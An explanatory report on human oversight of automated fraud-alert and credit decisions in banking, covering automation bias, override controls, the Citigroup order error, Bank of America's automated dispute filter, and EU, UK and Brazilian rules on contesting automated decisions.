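Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, can cause two kinds of error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem the system did not flag. A fraud analyst makes an error of commission by refusing an honest payment just because its score is high, and an error of omission by releasing a scam payment because the screen lists no warning signs.

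Researchers can measure commission errors by asking for a judgment before and after showing the machine's advice, and counting how often wrong advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, cites a meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera (2017) in which wrong advice from clinical decision-support software made a wrong judgment 26% more likely. Findings conflict on whether time pressure makes the problem worse.

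Automation bias may be weaker among professionals doing their usual work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. The four studies that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Fraud analysts are experts too, but they also have a reason to finish quickly when their queue is long.

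People can also trust a machine too little, and ignore its accurate recommendations or stop using it. This is called algorithm aversion, a term that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). According to *Trusting the Tool*, false alarms often cause it. About 93% of the imaginary bank's alerts are false alarms, so an analyst who has just released a dozen legitimate payments in a row may give the next alert too little attention.

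One officer in the Chinese lending study claimed to have better judgment than the model after more than ten years in the job. Chen and colleagues see signs of algorithm aversion in poor results with multiple-loan borrowers and in requests for documents that the AI had already processed. Both signs are indirect, since an officer might have a good reason to look at a bank statement again.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. Some participants had no AI, some had a discriminatory AI that used gender and nationality, and some had a fair AI that ignored both. Participants followed the two AIs equally often. The discriminatory AI influenced their choices,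 but they also overrode the fair one to suit their own preferences. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

Sometimes an override is worse for profit but better by another standard. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the most profitable recommendation when an explanation showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers. In terms of the release rule, they counted a harm that the AI left out. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they tended to avoid the explanations, which would have shown whether the AI was discriminating.

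### Reducing over-reliance

Having people decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduced over-reliance in research cited by *Trusting the Tool*. Yang and colleagues used this order with all 27 of their bankers, so their experiment can't show whether it helped.

Deciding first can also cause the opposite problem. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that people give less weight to advice far from their first opinion. An analyst who has already judged a payment legitimate may then dismiss a score that should have prompted a phone call. At 30 seconds each, the extra judgments would add nine hours of work a day at the imaginary bank, or about one and a half shifts.

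This remedy is harder to use in a fraud queue, because analysts know the system flagged each payment even if the screen hides the score. The bank could make the test fairer by mixing in some unflagged payments without telling analysts which ones they are, but reviewing them would take up scarce time.

*Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is much easier than working it out alone. When checking is hard, explanations may only make the advice more persuasive. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether they were right or wrong.

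The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests another remedy, which is to help people form accurate expectations of a system. Next to each score, a bank could show what share of recent payments with similar scores turned out to be fraudulent. The analyst could compare that share with the 4.3% limit and ask whether this payment is different. The figure might also keep an analyst who has just seen a dozen false alarms from releasing a payment without good reason.

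Participants in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The lending studies suggest asking operators to name a fact the model lacked or a contradiction in its reasons. A general feeling that the model is wrong would not be enough to justify an override, but it could be a reason to investigate further.

In July 2024, the Chinese lender began giving default rates as much weight as the number of approvals when it evaluated officers. Afterwards, what officers learned about family support and business prospects added more to profit, and ties to a borrower's home province did less harm. But the losses associated with algorithm aversion and fatigue grew. The company also separated its loan-approval and sales departments at about the same time, so the new policy may not explain all of these changes.

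### How far this applies to fraud alerts

The officers at the Chinese lender spent half an hour with each applicant, while *PixSim* assumes that a fraud analyst typically has an alert open for six minutes. The study closest to that pace is by Yang and colleagues, whose bankers assessed ten loans in about ten minutes and did not improve on the AI. But they also had no new facts, so we can't tell whether more time alone would have helped.

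A fraud analyst who phones the customer can learn the kind of private information that helped the lenders, especially about suspected account takeovers and mistakes in the bank's records. A borrower can lie but usually knows the truth, while a scam victim may not. The lending results are therefore a weaker guide to scams, even if the analyst has plenty of time.

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared people and AI models as advisers to investors. People endorsed fraudulent investments 13% to 14% of the time, while the AI models almost never did. People also reported holding back warnings in 16% to 26% of high-risk cases, although a language model that analysed their answers produced lower estimates. Pressure from an investor who wanted to go ahead did not significantly increase how often people held back warnings. The study did not test whether people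 improve an AI's decisions by overriding them.

The fraud-analyst experiments compared different screens but did not compare the analysts' decisions with what the system would have done alone. No published field experiment appears to have randomly varied whether fraud analysts can override a decision. There also seem to be no public figures for how many of the payments analysts release turn out to be fraudulent, or how many of those they refuse were legitimate.

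A bank could fill part of this gap by randomly assigning similar alerts from the review band to either an analyst or an automatic decision. It would need to count the fraudulent payments released and the legitimate payments refused in each group, and the money involved. It should report results for scams and account takeovers separately, because an average could hide that analysts are good at stopping one and bad at stopping the other. The hardest part would be finding out which refused payments were legitimate.

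## Who may override, and who answers for it

An analyst whose overrides usually improve on the model can still do serious harm with one bad override. Banks therefore restrict who may change which decisions and keep records so that someone can later find out why a payment went through. These safeguards take up some of the few minutes an analyst has to decide.

### Limits, warnings and blocks

The simplest restriction is by amount. Suppose the imaginary bank lets an analyst release payments of up to £5,000 alone and requires a senior analyst's agreement above that. This is convenient because the bank knows the amount exactly but can only estimate the chance of fraud. But a fraudster who guesses the limit can have the victim send nine payments of £4,900, so the limit should apply to the total of linked payments.

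Every limit on the amount an analyst may decide alone also creates another queue, for senior analysts. If 54 of the day's 1,080 alerts are for more than £5,000 and each takes a senior analyst ten minutes, the bank needs nine more hours of senior staff time a day, some of it at night. If nobody senior is on duty and the deadline is 30 minutes away, the case gets the default outcome.

Software can enforce a limit with a soft block, which staff can override, or a hard block, which they can't. A soft block suits a doubt that one more fact could settle, such as whether the customer knows a new payee. If no explanation could justify the payment, as with a transfer out of an account that a court has frozen, a hard block is better. Dutch banks, for example, must follow national limits on how much a customer can borrow, whatever their AI systems recommend (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021,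 *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*).

A hard block gives little protection if staff can easily change its settings. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity-derivatives traders at Citigroup's London investment firm changed a maximum-value limit 985 times without the approval the firm's policy required, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). A fraud manager who raises an alert threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 releases every payment that scores in between without looking at any of them, so changing the threshold deserves closer control than releasing one payment.

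Some banks also restrict what operators can see. At one bank that Kuiper and colleagues studied, a model marked mortgage applications with traffic-light colours. The bank told the employees who used it little about how it worked, so that they couldn't game it. The worry is reasonable, since an employee who knows which income figure turns the light green may be tempted to enter it. But an employee who sees only a colour has little basis for disagreeing with it. A log of who changed which entry would reduce that risk without hiding the reasons for the colour.

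### Second approval

Under a second-approval rule, one person proposes a release and another has to agree. With the accuracy that *PixSim* assumes for scams, and two analysts who judge independently, the rule would change the imaginary bank's results like this:

| | One analyst decides | Both must agree to release |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds released, out of 80 | 36 | 16 |
| Honest payments refused, out of 1,000 | 30 | 59 |

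If a missed fraud costs £2,000 and a wrongful block costs £90, the second opinion saves about £37,000 a day. It also requires 1,006 more six-minute reviews, or about 16 more shifts, so the gain is about £37 per extra review. Most of the gain comes from large payments, which is a good reason to require a second approval only above a certain amount.

The calculation doesn't hold if the second analyst trusts the first. If second analysts agree without checking in four out of five cases, the gain falls to about £7 per review. The bank can keep the second review independent by hiding the first decision until the second analyst has decided, but the second review then takes as long as the first.

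Citigroup adopted a rule of this kind after an error in May 2018. A client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price, and the exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff saw only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, with no price limit. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed the price up, and the firm lost US$2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. Citigroup told the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) that trading without a price limit would in future need a senior desk head's approval. A second approver might have noticed that the sale was missing, but only if they knew to expect one.

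### Reasons and later checks

A reason code is a label that the operator picks from a short list, such as "customer supplied an invoice" or "device record out of date". Codes let the bank count how often operators disagree with the model for each reason, which is difficult with free text. They work best when each names a fact that someone can check. If the list includes "looks genuine", busy operators will probably choose it for almost everything.

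A manager can then check a random sample of decisions. Refusals may reveal more mistakes than releases, although releases are the decisions that can lose the bank money. With the same assumed accuracy, one analyst deciding alone would release 1,006 payments, of which 3.6% are frauds, and refuse 74, of which 41% are honest. On average, twenty refusals would contain about eight mistakes, and twenty releases would contain fewer than one. Victims also tend to report the frauds that analysts let through, whereas a wrongly refused customer may just pay another way instead of complaining.

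### What a usable record contains

Here is an invented record for a payment to a builder, under the £5,000 limit described above.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Payment | £6,200 to a building firm, a new payee; order received 3 December 2026, 10:31 |
| Model and rule | Fraud model 4.2; rule 17, large first payment to a new payee |
| Score | 0.71; review band at the time, 0.40 to 0.90 |
| On the screen | Score, rule, payment history and a "new device" warning; analyst did not open the explanation |
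| Deadline | End of 4 December |
| Time taken | 9 minutes (opened 10:42, decided 10:51) |
| Evidence | Customer, phoned on the number held since 2019, described the work and sent an invoice; builder confirmed the account number by phone |
| Decision | Release |
| Reason code | Document that the model did not have |
| Operator | Analyst 112 |
| Approver | Senior analyst 31, who read the invoice and agreed at 10:58 |
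| Later outcome | Blank until the bank checks for a fraud report |

The call to the builder matters because fraudsters sometimes intercept a real invoice and change the account number. The model version and the review band matter because both may have changed by the time anyone asks about the case.

Banks are more likely to omit what the operator saw on the screen from the record. Including it protects an operator who made a sensible decision based on a display that was wrong.

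The time an operator spends on an alert can show that a payment was released without thought, but it is a poor way to rank staff, because analysts who know that the bank rewards speed will skip the phone call. Keeping the record also takes time. Software can fill in most of these fields, but if the operator's part takes one minute per alert, 1,080 alerts a day require 18 hours of writing, or nearly three shifts. The bank could ask for a full account only when an operator releases a large payment or refuses a customer who has objected.

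### Citigroup's US$444 billion order

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London firm meant to sell a basket of shares worth US$58 million. The order screen had one box for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second box, which created an order to sell US$444 billion of shares in 349 stocks.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's notice of the same day, the trader checked the size of the order in only one field, which normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index's price. A data feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

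At 08:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, 65 for hard blocks and 646 for soft ones. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and reading the whole list at one second a line would have taken about 12 minutes. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom and gave no figure because of the missing data. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings together, and chose to override them without reading the list. A final window showed the value of the remaining orders, about US$196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". By 08:56:40 the orders were reaching the trading algorithm.

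| What happened to the orders | Stocks | Value (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them in the order system | 58 | 248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | 7 billion |
| Other controls suspended them after trading began | 242 | 163 billion |
| Nothing suspended them before the trader cancelled | 42 | 24.6 billion |

These values and the US$1.4 billion of shares that the firm sold add up to the original US$444 billion. The firm sold only a small part of the total because the algorithm was spreading the orders over the day. At 09:07 the trader noticed an unexpected position in another system, and cancelled the order at 09:10 after several attempts. By then a European share index had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. The firm lost US$48 million.

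Colleagues whose job was to watch for such errors missed this one. The staff who monitored internal orders were on leave, and the team covering for them did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The second team emailed the covering team 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

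These were automated trading controls with fixed limits, not an AI model. The trader was also dismissing warnings about their own order, whereas a fraud analyst judges somebody else's payment. A payment system could still have the same weaknesses. Each stock had a hard limit of US$2 billion, but the basket as a whole had none, so 349 orders could in principle have totalled US$698 billion without any of them exceeding the limit. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit for whole baskets since 2013, set at US$4 billion by 2022. Another control suspended trading in a stock after its price moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

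The same orders would have reached the market without the soft warnings. In one respect the warnings may have been worse than nothing, because a bank that counts them as a safeguard has less reason to notice that it needs a hard block.

A fraud queue could have the same fault if it let an analyst who had fallen behind select 50 alerts and release them together. At the imaginary bank, about four of those 50 would be frauds. Without any override, the bank would refuse all the honest payments among them. Overriding an alert should therefore take some effort, and more when more money is at stake.

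Warnings would work better if the software grouped them by cause, put the largest amount first, and made the operator type the total before continuing. But the final window showed a total of US$196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended to sell, and the trader still clicked "OK". People who have just dismissed hundreds of warnings may not read the next one, so the most extreme cases need a hard block. Within two weeks Citigroup had added a US$4 billion limit on baskets in London, cut the limit for each stock to US$250 million, and returned the price control to 5%.

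The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes this as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. Both regulators accepted that the trader had made the original mistake but penalised the firm because its controls should have stopped it.

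### When only one kind of mistake counts

An analyst who releases a fraudulent payment may have to explain it to a manager, with the victim's name and the amount on file, but may never hear again about a legitimate payment they blocked. This gives the analyst a personal threshold for blocking payments that differs from the bank's.

The bank's limit for releasing a payment was a 4.3% chance of fraud. Suppose managers raise every missed fraud with the analyst, but only one wrongful block in 20. If the analyst gives each mistake the weight that managers give it, a wrongful block counts for £4.50 instead of £90, and the analyst's own limit falls to 0.2%. A suspected account takeover still has a 0.4% chance of being fraud after the customer has confirmed the payment by phone. That is low enough for the bank to want the payment released, but the analyst is safer refusing it. If managers never raise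 wrongful blocks, the analyst's limit is zero and the analyst has no reason to release anything.

Paperwork can also lead a tired analyst to refuse, if a release needs a reason, a document and a second signature while a refusal takes one click. Targets for the number of cases closed can encourage releases instead when releasing is quicker. For example, the Chinese loan officers who were behind in approvals made less profitable changes.

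Managers could judge each decision by what the analyst knew at the time. At the accuracy *PixSim* assumes for scams, an analyst who reviews 64 alerts in a shift releases about two frauds. A bank that treats each one as misconduct will either lose its analysts or teach them to refuse everything. It would do better to check a sample of decisions, count both released frauds and refused legitimate payments, weight these mistakes by the harm they cause, and discipline only people who ignored evidence or made up a reason.

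### Responsibility without control

Human review can also protect an organisation at the expense of the reviewer. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and its builders. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused on operators who had only partial control of complex machinery.

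Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them. Green argues that the requirement then makes a faulty algorithm seem safe to adopt and shifts responsibility to front-line staff. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review that case.

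A fraud analyst does not choose the model, the threshold or the length of the queue, and has about six minutes to correct an inconclusive score from the model. If a scam gets through, the record shows the analyst's number next to "Release".

People sometimes improve automated decisions, as the trade-credit lenders with a slider did. This counts against the claim that oversight generally fails. But the German bankers did not improve on their AI, which supports Green's demand for evidence in each case. Removing analysts to avoid blaming them unfairly would also leave honest customers with nobody to show an invoice to.

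The Citigroup case also shows that regulators may penalise a bank even when an employee made an obvious error. But that case involved a multi-million-dollar loss and two detailed investigations. An ordinary £2,000 scam will get neither a public notice nor a reconstruction of what was on the screen, so who takes the blame depends on the bank's own rules. It seems fair to hold analysts responsible only for what they had the time, evidence and authority to change, and to make a named manager answer for the threshold and the staffing.

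### What supervisors require in late 2026

The EU's AI Act has an article on human oversight, but it largely leaves out fraud alerts. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

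For banks, the main high-risk use is judging whether a person is creditworthy. The Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit this exception to systems whose main intended use is fraud detection, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Commission reads it narrowly. A model that only looks for suspicious payments would fall outside the high-risk category even without the exception, because it does not assess creditworthiness. Systems for detecting money laundering are not covered by the exception, but they also fall outside the category unless the bank uses them to judge credit. Systems that only monitor existing loans for internal risk purposes are outside it too.

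The draft classifies an AI system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to flag benefit applications for possible fraud, even when a case handler makes the decision, because the flag itself can lead to delay or refusal. A bank's fraud alert can also delay someone's rent payment, but the Act does not list bank fraud detection as high-risk.

Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, explains that adding a human reviewer does not change whether a system is high-risk, but a high-risk system needs human involvement to comply with the rules. Having an employee who can explain a credit decision but not change it would probably not satisfy Articles 14 and 26.

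The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also postponed these duties for credit scoring and the other listed uses until 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a private bank could keep an old credit model for years without meeting Article 14. Data-protection law gives customers separate rights over automated decisions.

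Britain relies more on holding individual managers responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators approve the people in a bank's most senior roles, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can act against that manager if they show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over the management of an outsourced computer migration that went badly wrong. Under model-risk principles in force since May 2024, the PRA also expects banks that use internal models to set their capital to make a senior manager responsible for how they manage all their models, including how they approve adjustments to forecasts.

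This regime focuses on whoever controls the budget and the thresholds, in line with Elish's argument. It does not specify how many alerts an analyst can properly review in an hour, and a manager can take steps that look reasonable, such as requiring a second signature, without checking whether anyone reads the file before signing.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, so they cover the fraud models that the EU's high-risk list leaves out. The parts on governance and risk management take effect in October 2027, and the controls over each system's life cycle a year later. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) explains that, in the version proposed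 in November 2025, those controls included human oversight, testing, fairness and transparency. The proposal asked institutions to apply them in proportion to the risk, which leaves each bank to decide how much review a blocked payment needs.

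## When a customer disputes a block

A customer who phones about a blocked payment gives the bank another chance to get the decision right. The customer often has information that neither the model nor the analyst had. But a customer coached by a scammer can be just as insistent as an honest one.

### From the call to the decision

Suppose the imaginary bank refuses a tenant's £2,000 deposit because the letting agent is a new payee and the tenant seems to be using a new phone. When the tenant calls to complain, the employee first has to check who is calling, because a thief who has taken over the account would also want the payment released. A date of birth proves little if the thief stole it along with the password. Calling back on a number the bank has held for years is safer. Checking identity documents in a branch is safer still, but takes longer.

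The tenant explains that the phone is two years old, which corrects an error in the model's data, and sends the tenancy agreement, which the model did not have. An operator who has the authority to release the payment then checks both and decides whether to do so. This should preferably be someone other than the analyst who refused the payment, since people can be slow to admit their own mistakes.

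If the operator sides with the tenant, the tenant may have to send the payment again, because the refusal ended the original order. If the operator upholds the block, the bank should give a reason the tenant can answer, list the evidence that would change the decision, and explain how to take the complaint further. British customers can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, the EU's new payment rules require that customers can reach human support, not only a chatbot, and that banks take part in out-of-court dispute resolution if a consumer chooses it.

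A good identity check is nearly enough to resolve a suspected account takeover, but it is almost no help with a suspected scam, because a customer who is being scammed will still pass it.

Suppose one analyst reviews each alert at the imaginary bank, with the accuracy that *PixSim* assumes for scams. The analysts would wrongly refuse 30 honest payments a day and correctly refuse 44 frauds. Suppose also that all 30 honest customers dispute the refusal, as do 35 of the 44 fraud victims because they still believe the scammer. More than half of the disputed payments would then be frauds, compared with about 7% of the original alerts. If the bank released every disputed payment, it would reverse most of its analysts' correct refusals.

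The table shows how further evidence might change the odds. The shares of customers who can produce each kind of evidence are invented.

| Evidence | Honest payments | Frauds | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer insists | 30 | 35 | 54% |
| The customer also sends an invoice (80% of honest customers, 60% of victims) | 24 | 21 | 47% |
| The payee confirms the account details on a number the analyst found independently (80% and 2%) | 24 | 0.7 | 3% |

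Only the last kind of evidence brings the chance of fraud below the 4.3% limit for releasing a payment. An invoice barely helps because a scammer can easily supply one. A call to the payee is more useful because the scammer does not control it, although it fails if the whole company is fake.

Scammers often tell victims what to say to the bank, or warn them that its staff are part of the fraud. The operator can ask questions the script may not cover, such as who supplied the account number and whether anyone told the customer to lie. Some customers will still want to pay after a clear warning. It is their money, even if the bank may have to refund them. If the operator can't name a specific remaining doubt, the bank should probably make the payment.

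### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America issued prepaid cards for unemployment benefits in 12 US states. Many cardholders reported withdrawals they had not made. These disputes were about money already withdrawn, not a block, but they show what can happen when software decides both the original case and the dispute.

According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022), until late September 2020 the bank's investigators could compare the place of a withdrawal with the customer's home and habits, look at cash-machine footage, or contact the customer. Claims surged that summer. On 28 September the bank began running claims through an automated filter with three indicators. It rejected any claim that met at least one indicator and froze the account without further investigation.

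According to the US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025), one indicator applied when a customer disputed a transaction made with a PIN and said that someone else had obtained the PIN. Every claim about a cash-machine withdrawal therefore met it. A correct PIN is some evidence that the real customer made a withdrawal, but thieves can copy a card's magnetic stripe and record the PIN as the customer types it. California's cards initially had a magnetic stripe but no chip. The filter could not separate victims of such thefts from people making false claims, because it treated the complaint as the sign of fraud.

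The bank had a serious fraud problem. Criminals were stealing billions of dollars from unemployment programmes, and American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims* reports that the bank called the fraud "perhaps the largest epidemic of consumer financial fraud in U.S. history" in court. But the bank also knew, or should have known, that the filter would reject genuine claims. In an internal presentation that September, staff acknowledged that identifying fraud required a detailed review of each account, which they called "unmanageable" given the volume.

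The CFPB found that the bank used the filter to reject about 188,000 claims from affected customers. At half an hour each, investigating them would have taken 94,000 hours, or about 80 full-time staff over the eight months the filter ran. At an assumed $50 an hour, that would have cost $4.7 million. The true workload was larger because the bank also received claims from criminals and others, which this figure leaves out. But even ten times the cost would have been well below the penalties the bank later paid.

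A frozen account was worse than a refused claim because customers could not withdraw their benefits and the bank would not accept new ones. Some went months without the money, which led to missed bills, evictions, foreclosures and repossessed cars. The bank also ran the filter on old claims and took back refunds it had already made on more than 11,000 of them in California.

Customers who tried to challenge these decisions struggled to reach anyone who could help. They could not report a disputed withdrawal online or in a branch, and from September to December 2020 they waited more than an hour on average to reach the team that took reports by phone. The only reason the bank gave in its rejection letter was that it believed the account or the claim had been "the subject of fraud or suspicious activity". The letter offered reconsideration, but at first did not mention that the account was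 frozen.

To unfreeze an account, Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's employment agency rather than to the bank. In July 2020 the agency had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 per person. In August it answered and resolved 1% of the calls it received. Until March 2021 the only exception was for customers whose complaints reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer or the press.

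From 18 March 2021, the bank blocked cards instead of freezing accounts and let customers verify their identity directly with the bank. It kept using the filter to reject claims until a court stopped this in June.

### What the courts and regulators ordered

*Preliminary Injunction* (2021), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, nearly sets out a working dispute process. Before rejecting a claim, the bank had to investigate it and explain its findings in writing. It had to reopen claims that only the filter had rejected and, if the customer asked, any other claim it had refused since January 2020. Customers could prove their identity by phone or in a branch. The bank also had to run a fraud line around the clock, with enough staff to keep the average wait to five minutes or less 90% of the time.

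The injunction also relied on an existing US rule that puts the burden of a slow investigation on the bank. A bank normally has ten business days to investigate a report of an unauthorised transfer. It can take up to 45 calendar days, or 90 in some cases, if it puts the disputed amount back in the customer's account while it investigates. The bank must prove that the customer authorised the transfer.

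In July 2022 the CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2022), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. The bank settled with the CFPB without admitting or denying its findings. It had to repay claims it had wrongly rejected, compensate customers for losing access to their money, and let them seek more if they could document larger losses. The CFPB also barred it from rejecting these claims or freezing these accounts solely because of an automated filter, but the bank may still use a filter to decide which claims need closer investigation.

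The OCC ended its order in June 2026 (RegReport, *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement*, 2026). The CFPB's order runs until at least July 2027 unless the agency ends it early, as it did with a similar order against U.S. Bank after about two years (CFPB, 2025). The CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A* page showed no termination in late June 2026.

Customers are still suing Bank of America. On 18 August 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the main claims of more than 100,000 Californians, according to *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), published by Altshuler Berzon, one of the law firms representing them. The Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026) also reports that the case will go to trial. A jury could still find for the bank.

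### Europe's right to human intervention

US regulators faulted Bank of America for failing to investigate, while European data-protection law limits decisions made without a person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person should be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 22 sets out these rights for contracts and consent, and the GDPR's preamble extends them to decisions authorised by law, such as those made to prevent fraud.

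In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-information agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. But if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant might have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

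This could matter to a bank that buys fraud scores from another company and nearly always follows them. It also suggests that a decision can still fall under Article 22 when an employee clicks "Refuse". In another 2023 case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for suspected fraud counted as automated because its staff had played little more than a symbolic part in them.

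The EU Court's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of February 2025 concerns what a person can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated her credit as poor. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach its result. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a formula would not. If the company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or data-protection authority must see the information and decide how much to disclose.

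### Does a blocked payment qualify?

The EU Court does not appear to have ruled on a blocked payment. A block can affect a customer's contractual right to have the bank carry out a valid order, which supports treating it as a legal effect. But it would be odd to apply Article 22 to every card payment that fails and then works on the second attempt. In their guidance, European data-protection authorities consider whether the effect on a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices is serious enough to deserve attention, and whether it lasts.

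On that basis, these are the most likely answers:

| What happens | Solely automated? | Significant effect? | Article 22 applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses a £60 purchase, and the customer uses another card | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Software holds a rent payment, and an analyst releases it after 20 minutes | The hold is | Probably not | Probably not |
| Software refuses a deposit, and the customer loses a flat | Yes | Probably | Probably |
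| Software freezes an account containing someone's only income | Yes | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| An analyst properly reviews and refuses the same deposit | No | Probably | No |

The second and third cases could begin with identical payments and scores, and the bank often can't tell in advance which customer will lose a flat. Offering everyone a human review on request would be safer than trying to predict who has a legal right to one. Article 22 protects only individuals, so a small company whose account the bank freezes needs another basis for its complaint.

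Even where the Article 22 right applies, the bank's response may come too late. The GDPR generally gives an organisation a month to respond to a request, and two more months if the request is complex. A customer disputing a credit score may be able to wait that long, but one whose rent payment is blocked cannot. Payment-delay rules or the bank's own deadlines therefore matter more to most customers than Article 22.

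The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a digital-rights group that opposes the change, the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission's draft would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among the member states dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that talks with the European Parliament could begin only after the Parliament had agreed its own position. No amendment to Article 22 had passed by early December, so the existing text still applies.

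### Britain's 2025 changes

Britain has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. A bank can now make most significant decisions automatically without needing one of the three old exceptions, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. In return, the bank must tell customers about the decision and let them give their side, get a person to intervene and contest the result.

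Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in it. This test fits the evidence on operators better than a rule that only requires a person to be present. The Act doesn't say how long the person must spend on the decision or how much authority they must have. Spending six minutes checking the facts would probably count as meaningful involvement, while approving the model's refusals without reading them probably would not.

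The Act also gives organisations a new, simpler legal basis for using personal data to prevent crime, but they cannot rely on it for significant decisions that are solely automated. A bank that wants software to refuse large payments without human involvement therefore needs a different basis, such as its ordinary legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the customer's.

### Brazil's seven-day deadline

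Brazil's newest rule concerns customers whom banks have marked as suspected fraudsters in the central directory for Pix payments. The Banco Central do Brasil's *Voto do BC 105 2025* (2025) explains that when the banks involved confirm a fraud report, the receiving bank must mark its customer. Since September 2025, a bank can also mark a customer because of a particular suspicious transaction.

The bank responsible must then reject every Pix payment to or from that customer, except refunds. Anyone who tries to pay the customer using a phone number or other identifier registered at that bank gets an error message, as slides from the Banco Central do Brasil (2025) show. The mark lasts five years, and other banks can see it.

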